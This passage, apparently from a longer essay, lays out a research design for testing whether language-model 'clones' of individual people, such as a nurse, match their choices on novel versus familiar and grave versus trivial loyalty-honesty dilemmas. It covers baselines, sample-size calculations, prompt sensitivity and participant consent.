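The nurse could get better evidence before giving a clone that kind of authority by testing it on held-out dilemmas. These are dilemmas she has answered, but the clone has never seen her answers or close variants of the dilemmas. She could then see how often it chose as she did. A test of the divergence claim must also compare how often they agree on novel high-stakes dilemmas with how often they agree on other kinds of question.

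No published study seems to have made that comparison, though a limited search of preprints could easily have missed one. The closest is the test from *Who Gets the Kidney?* described earlier, in which language models predicted held-out choices by 132 people. But every choice was about a kidney, with no unfamiliar or trivial topics for comparison, so the test couldn't show whether novelty or high stakes makes a person harder to predict.

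This design borrows from published methods where they exist, but nobody appears to have tried its main parts on clones. These proposed parts are the crossed comparison, the random withholding of themes, the novelty ratings and the friend's guess.

### The same conflict in four settings

If clones made more mistakes about the implant than about restaurants, the reason could be that the implant is less familiar, more serious, or involves different values. A crossed design varies novelty and stakes separately and keeps the value conflict the same.

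Conflicts between loyalty and honesty make good test cases because decent people resolve them differently. *Right vs. Right* (2024) draws on Kidder's distinction between moral temptations, where one option is wrong, and ethical dilemmas, where two real values conflict. Temptations are a poor test of a clone because almost everyone gives the same answer, and the base model probably does too.

The four combinations might look like this for the nurse. In each, a friend at work has done something wrong and made her promise not to tell, and someone asks her directly what happened.

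| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | He ate a colleague's lunch. | He gave a patient a fatal overdose, and another nurse may go to prison for it. |
| Novel | He ate a colleague's lunch, then had a doctor erase his memory of it. | He gave a patient a fatal overdose, then had a doctor erase his memory of it. Another nurse may go to prison. |

Her messages contain plenty about petty quarrels and drug errors but nothing about erased memories. The erasure also matters morally, because she can no longer persuade her friend to own up and would be exposing a man who believes he did nothing.

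Comparing columns within a row gives the effect of stakes, and comparing rows within a column gives the effect of novelty. Suppose the excess disagreement is 5 points in both familiar cases and 20 points in both novel ones. Novelty accounts for the whole difference. A researcher who had tested only the ordinary lunch and the erased overdose would also have found 5 points and 20 points, but might have attributed the difference to stakes.

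*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) provides a template for varying the stakes. It tests language models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime, and varies how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the culprit. For assault, the four levels of severity run from a shove in a hallway to a beating that hospitalizes the victim. The culprit can be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models weren't imitating particular people, but researchers could give the same scenarios to people and their clones.

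Those models favoured reporting more often as the crime got worse. If people do the same, nearly all of them may agree about the gravest cases, and even a poor clone would match them there. Researchers could try the dilemmas on other people first and pick ones that divide opinion to about the same degree in all four cells. But if grave dilemmas do produce more agreement, this selection removes a genuine reason for clones to do well on them. It would be best to give results for both the selected dilemmas and the full set.

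### Withholding whole themes

If the nurse's record includes her answers to nine dilemmas about erased memories, a tenth is hardly novel, even though the clone has never seen it. To test the clone on a novel dilemma, the researchers have to leave every dilemma on that theme out of the record.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) advise researchers to check for leaks by listing everything that goes into a clone's prompt and confirming that it contains neither the target question nor a paraphrase of it. One of their experiments suggests that this check is too weak for a test of novelty, because related answers can be very informative even when none of them repeats the question. Clones that received only the answers most closely related to a personality trait predicted that trait nearly as well as clones that received everything.

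The table above has another problem. Dilemmas about erased memories might be harder than dilemmas about drug errors, in which case clones would do worse on them for reasons unrelated to the record. Random assignment could solve this. The researchers choose eight themes that the person's record doesn't cover and write ten dilemmas for each, five trivial and five grave. The person answers all 80. A computer then picks four themes at random for each person. The clone receives none of the person's answers on those themes and six on each of the other four.

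The test uses the remaining four dilemmas from each theme, 32 in total, with eight for each combination of novelty and stakes. Each dilemma would be novel for about half of the clones and fairly familiar for the rest, so if clones did worse on a dilemma when it was novel, its difficulty couldn't be the reason.

The clone would still have seen the person weigh loyalty against honesty in other settings, so the test measures how well it applies her values in a new setting. A stricter version would withhold every dilemma in which loyalty conflicts with honesty.

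### Dilemmas that no model has read

Famous dilemmas are unsuitable because the base model has probably read them along with people's answers. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four older models reproduced people's judgements on 30 moral scenarios that were in or close to their training data, but they often missed changes in wording that altered the meaning. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two about equally.

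For each dilemma, a tester could write a variant that changes one decisive detail, such as whether the friend confessed in writing before the erasure. If the person's answer changes and the clone's doesn't, the clone may be responding to the type of story and ignoring the facts.

A tester can base new dilemmas on existing stories. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) presents 307 dilemmas, some based on film plots, which have more human detail than the usual thought experiments. But a base model may know how the film ends, so a tester who uses plots should pick obscure ones and change them. She should also write the dilemmas without the model she is testing and keep them offline until the study is over. As a further check, she can give the base model the first half of each dilemma and see whether it can complete the rest.

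The same paper added options to each dilemma, including a compromise. People and models both consistently preferred the compromises, and they agreed with each other more on these options. A forced choice between two extremes may therefore exaggerate how much a clone and a person disagree. The nurse, for example, could compromise by telling the investigator that the accused woman is innocent but refusing to say who did it. The tester could first ask an open question, then offer a list that includes a compromise, and then require a choice between telling and staying silent. The clone should get the same three questions in the same order.

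### The person answers first

The researchers should freeze the clone's record before the person sees any test dilemma. If the clone adds new messages to its record every night, and the nurse texts her sister about the man with the erased memory, the clone may find her answer in those texts.

She then gives her choice, her reasons and how confident she is, and rates how much she would mind if someone chose the other option for her. This rating measures how high she thinks the stakes are, which may differ from the researchers' view. Her reasons help to identify cases where the clone makes the same choice for a different reason. For example, she might stay silent because she believes she must keep her promise, while the clone stays silent because it predicts that the court will acquit the other nurse anyway. Raters who don't know who gave which explanation could score how closely the two agree.

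About two weeks later, she answers the 32 test dilemmas again with the names and minor details changed. She shouldn't see the clone's answers before then, because they might influence her. The researchers need this second set of answers to calculate excess disagreement.

Only after all this do the researchers question the clone.

### Asking the clone more than once

A clone's answer can depend on things that have nothing to do with the dilemma. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short anecdotes, about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell for example, before moral scenarios. Unpleasant anecdotes made one small Llama model over 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to follow the moral rule, even in scenarios with a clearly better option. Every kind of anecdote affected that model, including neutral ones. GPT-4.1,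 the only large model in the experiment, was steadier, and did not become reliably less likely to follow the rule in the ambiguous scenarios.

The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that describing the second patient first changed which patient Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred in 36% of scenarios, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference. A newer model may be less sensitive to order than these old ones, but a tester can't assume so.

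The tester could write five wordings of each dilemma and run each wording twice in each order of the options, for 20 answers per dilemma. Shaw and colleagues ran their scenarios in both orders and averaged the results. Each run should start a new session so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. Zhang and Ma recommend publishing the exact model version, the prompts and the temperature, since a change in any of these can change the result. The tester should also fix the wordings in advance, because trying several and reporting the one that best matches the nurse's answers would fit the clone to the test.

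The 20 answers measure how consistent the clone is on one dilemma, so they count as one dilemma, not 20, when the researchers work out how large the study has to be.

The tester has to ask the person and the clone the same question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asked each model whether it is right to report a crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models nearly always answered that reporting is right and gave similar answers about themselves, but predicted that people would report much less often. If a tester asked the nurse what she would do and her clone what would be right, much of their disagreement could come from the difference between the questions.

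### Rating novelty without the clone's help

If the clone's own base model rates how much each dilemma resembles the record, one oversight can cause both a wrong rating and a wrong answer, making it look as if novelty caused the error. Suppose the nurse once wrote that a promise to someone with dementia still binds her after he has forgotten it. That is a good clue to what she would do about an erased memory. If the model misses the connection, it will probably rate the dilemma as novel and also answer it badly.

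People should do the rating before anyone sees the clone's answers. The nurse can say whether she has ever faced or discussed anything similar. Two or more outsiders can then search her record and rate, from 1 to 7, how far it settles the answer. No one can read hundreds of thousands of messages, so for a record that large, a search tool built on a model unrelated to the clone's could find the most relevant passages. The tool may still miss the same clue as the clone's model, since different models learn from much of the same text, so the raters should also try their own searches.

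It would help to have the raters guess her answer as well, so that they don't rate an ordinary problem as novel just because it's set somewhere unusual, like Mars. If they all make the same guess and give the same passage as evidence, the dilemma isn't very novel.

The researchers can also use the ratings to see which themes they can randomise. Withholding the nurse's answers about drug errors wouldn't make the topic novel to her clone, because she often discusses it in her messages.

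### What to compare the clone with

A clone's agreement with the person means little until the researchers know how well someone could predict her answers without her record. Di Cursi and colleagues make this point about personality, where a low average error was not evidence that a model had captured an individual. The following comparisons should use the same dilemmas the clone is tested on.

If the **default answer** matches the nurse as often as her clone does, her record has added nothing.

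A **demographics-only clone** receives only facts such as her age, sex, education and politics. It may do worse than the default on grave dilemmas. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave models personas from different social groups and asked them which people a self-driving car should spare, in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. On critical dilemmas, the personas changed the models' choices more than the same social differences changed people's choices, and political labels had the largest influence. A full clone might beat the demographics-only clone only because stereotypes are so inaccurate, so it should have to beat the default as well.

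The **most common answer among the other participants** is a useful benchmark for measuring how much a clone adds to knowing what people in general would choose. It can be hard to beat. Across 14 kidney scenarios in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, only 17% of people's choices went against the majority, so always predicting the more popular patient would have been right 83% of the time. However, nobody could use this method on a dilemma that had never come up before.

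Comparing the clone with a **close friend's guesses** shows whether it would improve on the most likely alternative. The friend reads each dilemma and predicts the nurse's choice without discussing it with her. If her best friend was wrong 35% of the time, a 30% error rate would be a weak reason to reject the clone, even though it may sound too high for serious decisions.

As Wang and colleagues point out, shuffling all the clones' answers among the participants would leave the group average unchanged, even though no clone would then be matched to the right person. With little extra work, the researchers can also compare the nurse's answers with those of a **stranger's clone**. If a plumber's clone predicts her answers nearly as well as her own clone does, the clones may capture what people generally say but very little about her.

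Building each person's clone on two base models would help test premise 3. The two models will have opposite default answers on some dilemmas. If each clone tends to err towards its own model's default on these, the errors probably come from the base model rather than from gaps in the nurse's self-description.

### Where the person departs from the default

The most informative dilemmas are those where the nurse's choice differs from the default, because even a clone that ignored her record would match her on the others.

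Zhang and Ma report that the Twin-2K-500 data included a vaccine question to test for omission bias, the tendency to mind harm caused by acting more than harm caused by doing nothing. People typically refuse the vaccine about 45% of the time, but the clones refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the base model. Clones like these would score very well if tested only on people willing to have the vaccine, but they would be wrong about nearly everyone else.

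*SOLAR* (2025) predicts individual Reddit users' moral judgements. Two of the users judged situations unacceptable less than 8% of the time, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about each of them more than 92% of the time. The paper therefore uses macro F1, the average of separate scores for each verdict. If a user finds exactly 8% of situations unacceptable, the program scores about 0.96 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", an average of 0.48.

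It would be a mistake to test only the departures, though. Suppose the default matches the nurse on 70% of dilemmas. Her clone gets half of the other 30% right, but also errs on a tenth of the ones where the default was correct. Its overall disagreement is

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

Someone who tested the clone only on dilemmas where she departed from the default answer would report 50% disagreement. A clone that always gave the default answer would disagree with her on 100% of those dilemmas, but on 30% overall. The researchers should test the clone on every dilemma and report the disagreement rate for each of the two groups and for the full set.

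Some departures from the default answer will also be slips. If the nurse usually agrees with the default but was distracted that day, her slip will look like a distinctive view. Counting a departure only when she gives the same answer on the retest removes most of these slips.

### How many answers the study needs

Suppose the researchers expect clones to disagree with people on 20% of familiar grave dilemmas and 35% of novel ones. They want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one if it isn't. A standard formula gives the number of independent answers they need for each type:

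n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (b − a)²

where a is 0.20, b is 0.35 and m is their average, 0.275. The result is about 138.

For a single person, 138 dilemmas in each of the four cells makes 552. At three minutes each, they would take her almost 28 hours, before the retest. Long before the end, she would probably be bored and answering by habit, and erased memories would no longer be novel to her.

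With the eight dilemmas per cell in the design above, one person's results tell us very little. Even if the nurse's clone matched her on all eight novel grave dilemmas, its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence. The study therefore has to pool results from many people, which can show how well clones of a certain kind do in general but not whether the nurse's own clone is reliable.

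Pooled answers from the same person aren't independent, so more of them are needed. For example, a clone of someone with unusual values will fail on many dilemmas at once. If the correlation between errors for the same person is 0.1, collecting eight answers per person increases the number needed by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 235 answers per cell, or 30 people. Subtracting people's inconsistency adds more noise, so 30 is an optimistic minimum.

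Adding people doesn't make up for having too few dilemmas. Random assignment lets the researchers compare the same dilemma when it is novel and when it is familiar, but each dilemma is either grave or trivial, so the comparison of stakes rests on just 16 of each. A few odd stories could distort it even with a thousand participants. The study would need a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between clones, as Brunet recommends, and between dilemmas, much as Shaw and colleagues do for scenarios.

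### Which results would count

The researchers should say in advance which results would support the divergence claim. The table gives some possible patterns, with excess disagreement in percentage points.

| Familiar, low stakes | Familiar, high stakes | Novel, low stakes | Novel, high stakes | Divergence claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | Supported: only the combination causes trouble |
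| 5 | 12 | 13 | 20 | Supported: novelty and stakes each add to it |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 | Refuted: only novelty matters |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | Refuted: only stakes matter |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 | Refuted: clones do worst on novel trivia |

The third pattern would refute the claim that clones differ from people *most* on novel high-stakes dilemmas, but it would hardly reassure the nurse. Her clone would still do 15 points worse on the implant dilemma than on familiar questions, even though it would do no worse there than on an absurd question about lunch.

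The results support the claim only if the last cell is reliably higher than each of the other three. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that all three detect one could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. This is another reason the study would need more than 30 people.

Refuting the claim takes even more data, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. The researchers might decide that a gap of less than 5 points is too small to matter. If clones really disagreed with people on 20% of each type, shrinking the margin of error on the gap to 5 points would take nearly 500 independent answers of each type. With the same correlation as before, that would require about 105 people.

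Zhang and Ma also warn against relying on one measure of success, since a clone can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose everyone in the study, including the nurse, reports the overdose and keeps quiet about the lunch. A clone that does the same will track her answers closely across dilemmas, even if it captures nothing specific to her. It is harder for clones to predict, on a single dilemma, which people would tell and which wouldn't. In Zhang and Ma's data, correlations across one person's answers were medium to large, while most correlations across people on a single task were below 0.3, and clones did no better than chance on about half of the tasks. Zhang and Ma recommend reporting the two measures separately.

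A test that adds up answers into a loyalty score needs a separate check, because the same total could mean different things for a clone and a person. In one of Zhang and Ma's experiments, more than half of the personality questions contributed differently to the scores of clones and people. Zhang and Ma also advise repeating a study with other models and populations before generalising from it. A result from one base model and a group of American volunteers would be weak evidence about clones in general.

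### Real stakes and consent

Everything so far concerns what people say they would do, so even a clear result wouldn't show whether clones match what people actually do. Researchers can't arrange a fatal overdose to find out. They could offer real money, but a sum small enough for an ethics committee to approve might be too small to make the stakes high. They could also deceive people into thinking the harm was real, as in the experiments with mice and electric shocks. But with dilemmas this serious, some participants might go home believing they had sent an innocent woman to prison.

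A better option is to follow decisions that people are about to make anyway, such as whether to join an organ donor register or report a colleague to a regulator. Researchers would seal the clone's prediction until the person had decided, and the clone should have no part in the decision. They couldn't assign novelty or stakes at random, and might wait a long time for enough cases, but nobody would face a grave choice for the sake of the study.

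Brunet's plans for experiments on clones include rules on consent. Participants should know which personal data the researchers will use and for how long, and be able to withdraw that data. The researchers should protect the interviews, eventually destroy them, and prevent anyone from using the clone to impersonate the person outside the study. They should also consider the effect on people close to the participant. For example, the nurse's best friend might guess that she would let another nurse go to prison, and the nurse might want to know why.

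Her messages raise a harder problem, because other people wrote half of them. A patient's daughter who texted her never agreed to be part of an experiment, and it would be difficult to get consent from everyone who wrote to her over twenty years. The researchers could remove what other people wrote, which would make the clone worse, or build the record from interviews and dilemmas alone.
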